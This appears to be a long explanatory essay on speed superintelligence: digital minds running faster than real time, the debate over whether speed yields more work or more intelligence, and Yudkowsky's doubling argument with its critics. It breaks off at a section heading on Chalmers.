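# Speed superintelligence: how much more work a digital mind can do by running faster than real time

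## What speed superintelligence means

A speed superintelligence is a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described speed superintelligence in chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it in almost the same words. The definition doesn't require the system to be smarter than a person, so a competent engineer who did a hundred years of thinking in each calendar year would qualify.

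Bostrom also described two other forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing human group. A quality superintelligence, whatever its speed, can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains what "better" can mean with the example of a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. The example can be stretched to fit Bostrom's three forms. A speed superintelligence is like a baker who finishes in one minute a cake that takes everyone else an hour, a collective superintelligence is like a thousand ordinary bakers in a well-run factory, and a quality superintelligence is like a baker whose cakes nobody else could make even in a year.

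Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* requires the quality form to be at least as fast as a human mind, but the reading guide does not. The guide's looser definition is easier to work with because it lets speed and quality vary separately. By that definition, a machine that took a month over each answer could still count if no human could have found the answers.

In the guide's summary, Bostrom held that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each handles well by itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could spend its extra years designing a better mind, so speed might matter even to someone who thinks quality matters most in the long run.

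### Speedup factor, real time and subjective time

Bostrom's term for how much faster a digital mind runs is its "speedup factor", in a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces. Write it as k: the number of seconds of human-equivalent thinking that a mind does in one second of real time. Real time, or wall-clock time, is time by an ordinary clock. Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking the mind has done, so

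subjective time = k × real time.

A human being has k = 1, and anything slower has a k below 1. A mind with k = 50 does 50 weeks of thinking, or about a year's worth, in one week of real time. Delays also feel 50 times longer to it. If a colleague takes ten minutes to answer a question, the mind waits 500 subjective minutes, which is more than eight hours.

To a mind with a high k, the outside world would seem slow. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), as quoted in *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011), describes a sentient mind uploaded to a computer and running a thousand times faster than the original brain. If this mind watched the world through a video camera, everything would seem to have slowed down a thousandfold, and a door that swings shut in one second would seem to take about 17 minutes. "Subjective" here refers only to the amount of thinking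 done, so the arithmetic does not depend on whether a digital mind would experience anything.

A person's k stays at 1 because the brain's speed depends on the chemistry of its cells, and nobody can replace them with faster ones. Software can be sped up because a program specifies which steps to carry out and in what order, while the hardware determines how long each step takes. On a machine that runs twice as fast, the same steps give the same result in half the time. The owner can also slow the program down or pause it.

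*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) uses two emulated people, Anna and Ben, to explain how speed affects the cost of running a digital mind. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory, since her mind contains no more than his. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* imagines a society of such minds, expects them to run at many different speeds. He calls a mind running at 1,000 times human speed a "kilo-em" and one running at a thousandth of human speed a "milli-em". Below some speed, memory becomes the main cost, so slowing down further saves little. Grace reports Hanson's middle estimate of that speed, which is very rough, as one ten-billionth of human speed. A mind running that slowly since the beginning of the universe would have lived through about a year.

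### Emulations and language-model agents

Two kinds of digital mind come up in these arguments. One is the whole brain emulation, a detailed working model of a particular brain, run on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

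Nobody has emulated a human brain, and existing work is on much smaller animals. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a group at UC Berkeley published a model of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain in 2024. The model reproduced some of the activity involved in feeding and grooming. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the company Eon Systems went further by connecting a fly-brain model to a virtual body, which produced several behaviours. Google has also mapped a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. That system has more than 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

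The closest thing to a human-scale model shows that k can be small. Asimov Press describes how researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity takes ten hours. The model was also heavily simplified. The researchers inferred the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections it should have. Asimov Press expects a proper human emulation within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

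Language-model agents, by contrast, are already in use. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 75 words a second. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that works through a task over many steps. Asimov Press compares these models and brains to aeroplanes and birds, which do some of the same things with different designs.

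That difference makes k harder to determine for a language model than for an emulation. For an emulation, k is how fast the model runs compared with the brain it copies. A language model has no original to compare it with, so k has to come from timing the model and a person on the same work, and it may differ from task to task. Comparing words per second is not enough, because a model may need more or fewer words than a person to reach the same result. Fast output alone also does not make an agent a speed superintelligence, which by definition must be able to do everything a human mind can do. Emulations are therefore cleaner to use in thought experiments, but nearly all the evidence comes from language models.

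### Speed, hours and copies

People often say that AI "works faster" when they mean one of several things. A digital mind may think faster than a person, with k above 1. It may think at human speed but work around the clock, which gives it 168 hours a week instead of the standard 40, or 4.2 times as many. Or its owner may run many copies of it at once.

Running faster and never stopping are separate advantages that multiply, which makes them easy to confuse. A mind with k = 50 that never stops gets 8,400 subjective hours out of a week. That equals 50 calendar weeks of thinking, or 210 forty-hour working weeks, which is about four years in an ordinary job. The first figure comes from speed alone, while the second also includes a factor of 4.2 from working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. A faithful copy of a human brain might need sleep, which would reduce that factor.

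How much extra speed or extra workers help depends on whether the work is serial or parallel. In serial work, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra workers can't shorten it. Parallel work can be split among many workers. Peeling a sack of potatoes is parallel, and ten people will finish it in about a tenth of the time. Knitting a scarf is serial, since each row is knitted onto the one before. Ten knitters can make ten scarves in the time one knitter makes one, but they can't finish the first scarf any sooner, whereas a single knitter working ten times as fast would finish it in a tenth of the time.

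Suppose there are 100 independent tasks, each requiring 40 hours of human thinking that must be done in sequence.

| Who does the work | One task | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 40 hours a week | 1 week | 100 weeks |
| One digital mind, k = 1, round the clock | 40 hours | about 24 weeks |
| 100 copies, k = 1, round the clock | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| One digital mind, k = 50, round the clock | 48 minutes | 80 hours |

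The hundred copies finish all the tasks in 40 hours, half the time the fast mind needs. But they finish nothing before then, while the fast mind delivers its first result in under an hour. If each task depended on the result of the one before, the copies would take about 24 weeks, while the fast mind would still take 80 hours.

*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search.

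### Where the idea came from

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Chalmers 2010, *The Singularity*). Good's definition of such a machine is based on ability rather than speed.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff brought time into the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that the rate of improvement depends on how many computer scientists are at work. Once machines as capable as scientists have doubled that community, costs halve every two years. Cheaper computing pays for more machine scientists, who reduce its cost further, and on one set of assumptions the equations reach infinity in about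 11 years. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally and thought a hundredfold growth in the community's capacity was more realistic. Chalmers credits him with the argument for a "speed explosion". That seems a little generous, because the equations describe a growing community of researchers and do not require any of them to think faster.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the "fast thinking" form of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". He contrasted it with a "strong" kind that would be more than a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed, and he thought the strong kind was the better guide to the future. A 1998 mailing-list *FAQ* made nearly the same distinction, using the terms weak and strong superintelligence.

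Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued that faster machine researchers would bring each doubling of computing speed sooner than the last. The new element in his argument was to count the time between doublings in subjective years. He announced the essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes its argument in full.

Chalmers then distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. He argued that either could happen without the other, and stipulated that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. In 2014, Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms, adding collective superintelligence to speed and quality superintelligence. His simplest example of speed superintelligence was a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware, with speedup factors of ten thousand and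 a million as illustrations.

### Three positions on what speed is worth

People disagree about how much more work a mind could do with a large k. On the proportional view, work increases in proportion to speed, so a mind with k = 50 would do in a week about what a human mind would do in a year. Some critics distinguish speed from intelligence. They say the value of a year of thinking depends on what the mind can understand, and some problems may stay beyond it however long it works. Other critics accept that the mind could do a year of good thinking in a week, but argue that if a project also needs experiments, deliveries or decisions by other people, those steps will take as long as before and limit how quickly the project can be finished.

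## The case that work grows in proportion to speed

The proportional view is the simplest of the three to state, and most of the case for it is arithmetic. Take a task that a person could do, and a digital mind with the same abilities as that person and a speedup factor of k. The argument then goes:

1. The task takes a fixed amount of thinking, which is T hours at human speed.
2. The digital mind does that thinking in T/k hours of real time.
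3. Nothing else holds the task up.
4. So the mind finishes the task in T/k hours, and over any stretch of real time it does k times the work.

Each premise has critics. People who say that speed is not intelligence reject premise 1 for the hardest problems, because a human-level mind might never solve them, which would leave no finite T to divide by k. Premise 2 depends on whether engineers can build hardware that runs the mind k times as fast at a price worth paying. People who say that thinking is only part of most work reject premise 3.

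The conclusion also depends on a supply of further tasks that are no harder than the first. In a field where people solve the easy problems first, T grows from one problem to the next. A mind that does 50 times as much thinking would then get fewer than 50 times as many results.

The argument is strongest for work that people do using only thought and text, such as proving theorems or writing software. People have finished many such tasks, so T is clearly finite, and little of the work involves waiting. Bostrom wrote more broadly, in a 2009 essay for the website Edge, that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If that is right, faster thinking would matter a great deal, but once thinking goes 50 times faster, the second-biggest limit may become the biggest.

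"Work" here means the number of tasks finished, which can differ a lot from their value. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the economics of faster computing, Sandberg (2018) pointed out that value rises in proportion to speed only if the extra supply doesn't noticeably lower the price. Value can also rise faster than speed. A weather forecast that would be useless if it took years to calculate becomes valuable when it takes a few hours. Sandberg's example of an airbag has a much shorter deadline, because the control unit has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to inflate it.

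### Bostrom's examples

In the passage that Milan reproduces, Bostrom illustrated speed superintelligence with four examples. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. It could watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for what would feel like several hours. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The calculations in the table check these claims for a book that takes eight hours to read, a four-hour afternoon, an eight-hour working day and a drop of one metre.

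| Example | k | Real time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a book | 10,000 | 2.9 seconds | 8 hours |
| Writing a thesis | 10,000 | 4 hours | 40,000 hours |
| A millennium of work | 1,000,000 | 8 hours | 8 million hours |
| Watching the teacup fall | 10,000 | 0.45 seconds | 75 minutes |

The claim about the book is correct, and the claim about the thesis is conservative. At 2,000 working hours a year, 40,000 hours is 20 years of full-time work, several times what most people need for a PhD.

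Eight million hours is about 913 calendar years, counting nights and weekends, which is close to Bostrom's millennium. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to put in the same time, so Bostrom's figure is too low by a factor of four if "a millennium of intellectual work" means a thousand ordinary working years. Either way, this is the work of one person, which is far less than the intellectual work humanity as a whole did in the last thousand years.

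The teacup is the only example that doesn't work as stated. An object dropped from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to land, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A one-metre fall therefore takes 0.45 seconds, which is about 75 subjective minutes for a mind running 10,000 times faster than real time. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from almost six metres up, or the mind would need a k of about 24,000.

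Bostrom added that the mind would have time to order a replacement cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. It could read and nap in that time if the papers were short, but ordering a cup is harder because the shop's computers run in real time. If the order took five exchanges with the shop's website, at a tenth of a second each, it would take half a second, and the cup would hit the carpet first. Each exchange would feel to the mind like a wait of nearly 17 minutes. Reading the book would also be slow if it were printed on paper, since turning 150 leaves at one per second takes two and a half minutes. Even these examples need premise 3, and they work best when everything the mind uses is already in its own memory.

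### What a long stretch of thinking adds

For many tasks, 40,000 hours of thinking by one mind are worth more than one hour each by 40,000 minds, because a single mind remembers what it has already worked out. The argument so far has not included this difference.

Learning a new profession can take five years of full-time study, or about 10,000 hours. A mind with k = 50 that never stops could do that much studying in a little over eight days. In a month it could study statistics, then molecular biology, then chip design, and apply all three to one problem. It could work the 80,000 hours of a forty-year career in less than ten weeks. These figures cover only what can be learned by reading and thinking. Surgery, for example, also takes practice on patients.

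Speed would also help with long projects. When a project takes decades, some of the people working on it leave, and their successors have to reconstruct from notes why earlier decisions were made. A fast mind could make the first decision and the last within the same few weeks of real time and still remember the reasons for both. Remembering them matters most in serial work, where an early mistake can spoil everything built on it.

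Solomonoff also argued, in an afterthought to the 1985 paper, that two experts in the same head are better than two in the same room. Scientists mostly cooperate by talking, which carries little information, and they cannot easily access ideas that a colleague has not put into words. The parts of one large machine would share everything in full detail. Solomonoff therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science.

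If the same is true of speed, the proportional view underestimates the gain. But Solomonoff offered no measurements, and the afterthought is about larger machines, whose parts all work at once. A fast mind gets the benefit only by studying one subject after another and remembering them all. It also lacks the variety of a group. *Superintelligence 5* raises this as a possible exception to the rule that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, and answers that one fast system could try different approaches at different times. It could, but a person can stay attached to a bad idea for decades, and a copy of that person might do the same at high speed.

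If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it also gets less new information per subjective hour. Hutter expected such a mind to make better decisions, because it can reflect longer on each thing it observes, but he suspected that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information.

### The doubling argument

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring Into the Singularity* applied the proportional view to the researchers who make computers faster. It starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Because researchers produce each doubling, it is more accurate to say that speed doubles with every two years of their work. If AIs as capable as the researchers took over, running on the computers they were improving, each doubling would still take two years of work, but those would be subjective years, and the AIs would get through them in less real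 time after each doubling.

The first doubling takes two years of real time, because the AIs start at k = 1. The second takes one year, because they now run at k = 2, and the third takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

In this speed explosion, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so on paper the speed becomes infinite. After n doublings, k is 2ⁿ and the time left is 4/2ⁿ years. The AIs would pass k = 1,000 with about a day and a half left and k = 1,000,000 with about two minutes left. For the next doubling, somebody would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move the AIs onto them in about one minute.

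This is where the argument fails, because chip factories do not speed up along with the designers. Suppose that of the two years each doubling takes, one is thinking and the other is building equipment and making chips. Only the thinking gets faster, so a doubling takes 1/k + 1 years. The first takes two years, the second takes one and a half, the third takes one and a quarter, and none ever takes less than one. Ten doublings take 12 years, compared with 20 at human speed. That is a useful gain, but the total no longer converges, and even infinitely fast designers could do no better than halve the time. (The general rule is Amdahl's law.)

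Hutter accepted that factories would still have to make the hardware, but expected the fast minds to send them plans for better machines, which would then build even better ones. That could shorten the year spent on manufacturing. But the four-year limit would hold only if manufacturing time kept halving along with thinking time, and there is no reason in the doubling argument to expect that.

In November 1996, Hanson suggested on a mailing list that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest*, replied that extra smartness wasn't needed. He argued that a "recursive" Moore's law, in which the computers themselves produce the doublings, would outpace any task however its difficulty grew. (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the name is often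 used loosely for computing speed.) Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest*, answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years.

Two years later, Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Singularity* that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over half a century, but doublings had not sped up in proportion. He also didn't think that putting lots of people to work on computers in 1700 would have achieved much. This is good evidence against the idea that progress rises in proportion to research effort, but it concerns adding more researchers, who work in parallel. Faster researchers would also finish serial work sooner, and there are no historical examples of them.

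Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, disputed Yudkowsky's premise that the two-year doubling was the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that the result had been steady exponential growth. He saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

Yudkowsky then gave up much of the claim in *Re: Singularity* (1998). Yudkowsky wrote that the scenario was an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible situation, partly because nothing justified assuming that doublings would continue forever. The scenario also left out increases in intelligence, which Yudkowsky thought mattered more. Chalmers noted that the essay was labeled "obsolete" by 2010. Chalmers agreed that physics rules out infinite speed, but still thought the argument gave some reason to expect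 speeds far beyond human ones.

Yudkowsky made the argument more carefully in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), which distinguishes engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling might take 17 months instead of 18, because computer speed was not what held them back. (A commenter objected that the effect could be larger, since chip design relies heavily on simulation.) If the engineers themselves were software, chips six doublings ahead would make everything they did 2⁶, or 64, times faster. This is a fair answer to Sullivan, whose example was about engineers using computers.

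The essay also puts the argument into an equation. Let y be the subjective time that researchers have spent so far, t the real time, and R(y) the computer speed that y years of research produce. If the researchers run on those computers, then

dy/dt = R(y).

If R doubles every two subjective years, y becomes infinite after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9. This is less than four because speed now rises smoothly, so the researchers don't have to wait two subjective years for each improvement. If R levels off, so does the speed. The equation therefore gives an explosion only if research keeps raising R exponentially.

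Yudkowsky got around the factory problem by stipulating that robots, sensors and the rest of the economy speed up too, though he said this scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". These stipulations make premise 3 true by assumption, so they don't show whether anything like it could be true of a real economy.

### Clock speeds since 1996

The doubling argument also rested on the assumption that computers would keep getting faster, and for a few years they did. In 1996, a fast desktop processor ran at about 200 megahertz, or 200 million clock cycles a second. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) lists a 3,200-megahertz Pentium 4 from February 2004. That is 16 times as fast, or four doublings in about eight years, which matches Yudkowsky's rate.

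Then clock speeds nearly stopped rising. They have stayed at around 4 gigahertz (4,000 megahertz) since about 2005, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in *Dennard scaling* (jpluimers, 2025). As transistors shrank, they leaked more current and the chips ran hotter. If clock speeds had kept doubling every two years from 2004, a processor in early 2026 would have run at more than 6,500 gigahertz.

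Hobbyists who push chips past their rated speeds, often cooling them with liquid nitrogen, met much the same limit. They reached 6 gigahertz in 2004 and 8 in early 2007, but did not reach 9 until the end of 2022, according to TechSpot's *CPU overclockers hit a ceiling, and it happened about 17 years ago*.

Clock speed understates progress, because newer chips do more in each cycle. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* measures how fast a processor gets through a single sequence of instructions, which is a better guide to the speed of serial thinking. By that measure, mainstream processors became 28 times faster between 1996 and 2004, but only 4.6 times faster in the next eight years. The doubling time lengthened from about 20 months to more than three and a half years. Chipmakers increasingly added cores instead, which speeds up a mind only if its thinking can be divided among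 them.

Yudkowsky's equation allows for a stall like this. If human engineers would need ten years to get chips improving again, engineers running at k = 50 would need about ten weeks. But this holds only if thinking alone can solve the problem. If the solution takes years of testing new materials in a factory, fast engineers would have to wait for the results too.

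## The case that speed is not intelligence

In the essay that distinguished weak from strong superhumanity, Vinge imagined a dog whose mind ran extremely fast. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce a single human insight, and left the answer to the reader. At k = 1,000, the dog would live those thousand years in one calendar year. It might learn everything a dog can know about its garden, but it presumably wouldn't discover algebra.

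No amount of thinking would let a dog solve a page of algebra, yet the proportional view assumes that a task takes a fixed amount of thinking. If some problems are to people what algebra is to dogs, a human-level mind won't solve them at k = 50 or at k = 1,000,000.

Vinge still took weak superhumanity seriously. He had little doubt that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its captors would find a way out within some years of its own time, but he expected such a mind to burn out in a few weeks of outside time. Later in the essay, he wrote that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. This idea is untested, but if it is right, a mind at k = 1,000,000 could run out of new thoughts in a day or two, since three thousand subjective years would take about 26 hours.

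Vinge found strong superhumanity harder to describe. He suggested that such minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. Running a mind faster does not give it these abilities, because they depend on how the mind is built.

The dog example shows that speed and ability can vary independently. Hutter observes the same thing in existing animals, since people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. The example is weaker evidence that anything could be as far above people in intelligence as people are above dogs. Hutter knew of no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale, and Chalmers, in a reply to critics, thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limit. But a human with enough time might still be able to reach a higher level. People can write down a method and follow it, which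 dogs can't, and the best reply to Vinge relies on that difference.

### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Hutter asked what happens to the quality of decisions when a mind, its surroundings or both run faster. Suppose a patient's monitor gives a new reading every minute, and a doctor has to decide after each one whether to change the treatment. The table shows what a tenfold speedup does in each case.

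| What runs ten times faster | Readings per minute of the doctor's thinking | Thinking time per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 minute |
| Doctor and patient | 1 | 1 minute |
| Only the patient | 10 | 6 seconds |
| Only the doctor | 0.1 | 10 minutes |

If doctor and patient both speed up tenfold, the doctor makes exactly the same decisions and finishes the shift in a tenth of the time. Hutter argued that the change has no net effect without an outside clock. Chalmers agreed that the people inside might not detect a perfectly uniform speedup, but thought that some processes would probably stay at their old speed and reveal it. Under the proportional view, this case is a tenfold gain because the doctor makes ten times as many decisions per hour of real time, but Hutter's point is that none of them is any better.

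Speeding up only the patient is the same as slowing down the doctor. The doctor sees ten readings in each minute of thinking and can spot trends sooner, but has only six seconds to consider each one. In Hutter's terms, decisions become better informed but less reasoned. He compared this to working with slow colleagues who speed up. You would get more done, although it would feel as if you had slowed down. He didn't expect the gain to go on forever, because a mind with limited computing power can search and use only so much information.

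A speed superintelligence in the ordinary world is like the doctor who speeds up alone. With ten minutes per reading, the doctor can recheck the diagnosis, consider rare diseases and plan for whatever the next reading might show. The decisions should improve, but the doctor gets no extra facts about the patient. If two diseases would have produced the same readings so far, the doctor can't tell them apart by thinking harder. At k = 1,000,000, the next reading is almost two subjective years away, and most of that time would probably be wasted.

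So Hutter's analysis does not make speed irrelevant to intelligence. Measured by the patient's clock, a faster doctor makes more intelligent decisions.

Hutter also asked whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same output for the same input. Most people would probably say no. But the question covers only a mind that uses its speed to finish early. A mind that uses its speed to do more thinking may reach a different answer, as a doctor may when thinking for ten minutes instead of one.

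### Games with a best possible move

People already solve some problems as well as they can be solved. A careful child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and two perfect players always draw. A mind with k = 1,000,000 would choose its moves a million times faster but still draw against a perfect player. Hutter wrote that a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe could have a speed explosion but no intelligence explosion.

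Chess also has a best strategy, at least in theory. A player could find it by minimax search, which follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. Hutter considered this computationally infeasible for chess in our universe. He added that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. A chess program can therefore keep improving with more speed without ever playing perfectly.

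Unlike "ten times as fast", "ten times as intelligent" has no clear meaning until somebody chooses a scale. Hutter gave perfect chess an intelligence score, I, of 1 and imagined a program whose score rises steadily towards it. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks tiny. On another scale, 1/(1 − I), the same program goes from 100 to 1,000 and its score grows towards infinity. Hutter found the first scale more plausible and did not think the infinity on the second would be a real intelligence explosion.

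Performance may have a ceiling outside games too. Hutter measured intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with scores from zero to one. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decisions but could not run on any real computer. If people were already close to that score, machines could outdo them mainly by being faster or having more information, so a low ceiling would weaken the case for quality superintelligence more than the case for speed superintelligence. Hutter doubted that people are so close, though he couldn't rule it out.

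### Can enough speed turn into quality?

The best reply to Vinge comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape, following a fixed table of rules. It can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can, and a person with enough paper and patience can follow its rules by hand. If a superintelligent mind is a computable process, a person could work through it step by step, and a fast enough person could do so quickly.

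Bostrom (1997) made this argument in *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, and then extended it with a thought experiment about poodles. Twenty poodles learn to respond to coloured lights by pressing with a paw, so that together they perform the basic operations of a Turing machine. Their brains are then uploaded to an enormous computer, where they run back and forth along a virtual tape. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. With the right program on the tape, the dogs perform "amazing feats of genius".

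If poodles could carry out the steps of a superintelligent program, that wouldn't show much about what poodles can understand. Yudkowsky replied that the intelligence belongs to the program, whoever carries out its steps. Sandberg compared the dogs to neurons, which aren't intelligent either. He distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time, and said that speed increases only the second. Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, added that Bostrom had assumed the program already existed, when what matters is how difficult it is to create. He said that anyone who already had such a program would do better to run it on a computer.

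Bostrom conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and called his own message "rather silly". But he thought that a general recipe for intelligence might fit on the back of an envelope. He suggested that somebody clever might find it in an afternoon, and that nobody had because it would be far too inefficient to use. He guessed that a person of normal intelligence with some programming knowledge and an arbitrarily powerful computer could learn to build a superintelligence in less than a week.

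Even if Bostrom is right about the recipe, the argument has to get past several practical difficulties.

Following a method is much easier than finding one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* imagined giving a monkey an absurdly fast universal computer. The monkey would know that it wanted bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them. Finney doubted that an average person could ever come up with general relativity, however long they thought about it, and proposed testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on the hardest Mensa problems. He wanted to know what a millionfold speedup would do for someone using only their own reasoning. Bostrom answered that the person would be a superintelligence if somebody had taught them the method, which leaves Finney's question open.

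**Avoiding mistakes.** Another commenter argued that people are too inaccurate to act as Turing machines. This problem is probably the easiest to solve. Suppose a person gets one step in twenty wrong, and the errors are independent. If the person does each step 39 times and takes the majority answer, a calculation of a trillion steps has less than a 1% chance of containing an error. This makes the work 39 times slower, which is acceptable at k = 1,000,000. The errors must be independent, though, because repetition doesn't help a person who misunderstands a rule and gets it wrong every time.

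Nobody can keep more than a few items in mind at once, so the rest has to go on paper, and the paper has to be sped up as much as the person is. Suppose someone running a million times faster than real time tries to emulate a cleverer brain of 86 billion neurons by hand. If updating one neuron takes one subjective second, and the brain needs a thousand updates of every neuron for each second of its thinking, then one second of its thought takes 86 million seconds of real time, or about 2.7 years. The result might count as a quality superintelligence, but an extremely slow one.

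**Searching.** A person who doesn't have the procedure can try possibilities until one works, but the number of possibilities often grows exponentially. Take a board game in which each extra step of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by 30. Looking d steps ahead means examining 30ᵈ positions. A mind with speedup factor k can examine k times as many in the same real time, so it can look further ahead by

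log k / log 30 steps.

| Speedup factor | Extra steps of lookahead |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 |

With 30 possible moves at each step, a millionfold speedup lets a player look about four steps further ahead. A human-speed player who can tell which three of the 30 moves deserve attention must examine 3¹², or about 530,000, positions to look twelve steps ahead. Someone who checks all 30 moves each time must examine 30¹² positions to see equally far, a trillion times as many. Good judgement about what to ignore helps more here than any speedup that Bostrom used as an illustration.

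Four steps may still be enough to win the game, and a fast mind could spend part of its time working out which moves to ignore, as human chess players have done, instead of searching blindly. But blind search for a superintelligent program would be hopeless, because each extra binary digit doubles the number of candidate programs. A millionfold speedup allows for programs only 20 digits longer, less than three characters of text.

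The step-by-step argument establishes only that people could in principle do any computable task, which is a very weak conclusion. Chalmers pointed out, in answer to a different objection, that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same class of computing systems, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Quality superintelligence means doing what humans cannot do in practice, which includes any task that would take a fast human longer than the age of the universe.

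### When extra speed gives better answers

An anytime algorithm is one that a user can stop at any moment to get the best answer it has found so far. Suppose a program plans routes for a delivery van. After one second it has a reasonable route, and after a minute it has a shorter one. If the driver can wait only a second, a computer that runs 60 times faster will supply the shorter route in that time. The driver gets a better route after the usual wait and can't tell whether the company bought a faster computer or a cleverer program.

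Hutter pointed out that many AI algorithms work this way, and concluded that drawing a clear line between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial". Part of the difficulty is that the same speedup can give the user either the same answer sooner or a better answer by the same deadline. Sandberg's claim that speed only increases the number of problems solved is true in the first case and can be false in the second.

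Extra speed may eventually stop improving the quality of answers. Hutter wrote that some algorithms, given unlimited computing power, find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems such as search and planning. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they level off short of the best answer. Past that point, more speed only produces the same imperfect answer sooner. Where a person or a language model levels off would have to be measured.

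A reply on *Superintelligence 5* suggests another way to tell speed from quality. Making a computer 10% faster slightly shortens every task it could already do, while making its algorithm slightly more accurate can suddenly turn some impossible tasks into easy ones. For example, a program that always gets within 20% of the best answer is no use to somebody who needs 15%, however fast it runs, but a slightly more accurate version might be enough. This test works well for algorithms with a fixed accuracy, but an anytime algorithm, which improves its answer as it runs, can cross the same threshold by running longer.

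Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that intelligence grows less than proportionally with processing speed and other hardware capacities. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown proportionally, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad found implausible. The lookahead table shows one way intelligence can grow more slowly than speed, since multiplying the speed only adds steps. But Hutter's two chess scales show that whether growth is proportional depends on how one measures intelligence, which is a problem for both Thorstad and his opponents. Thorstad's argument also doesn't challenge the narrower claim about work. A mind 50 times faster and no more intelligent can still finish 50 times as many tasks of a kind it already knows how to do.

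Chalmers agreed with Hutter that the line is hard to draw. He suggested separating improvements in speed from improvements in the algorithm, a distinction people can draw reasonably well, and then simply deciding which to call increases in intelligence.

### Chalmers on speed and intelligence explosions

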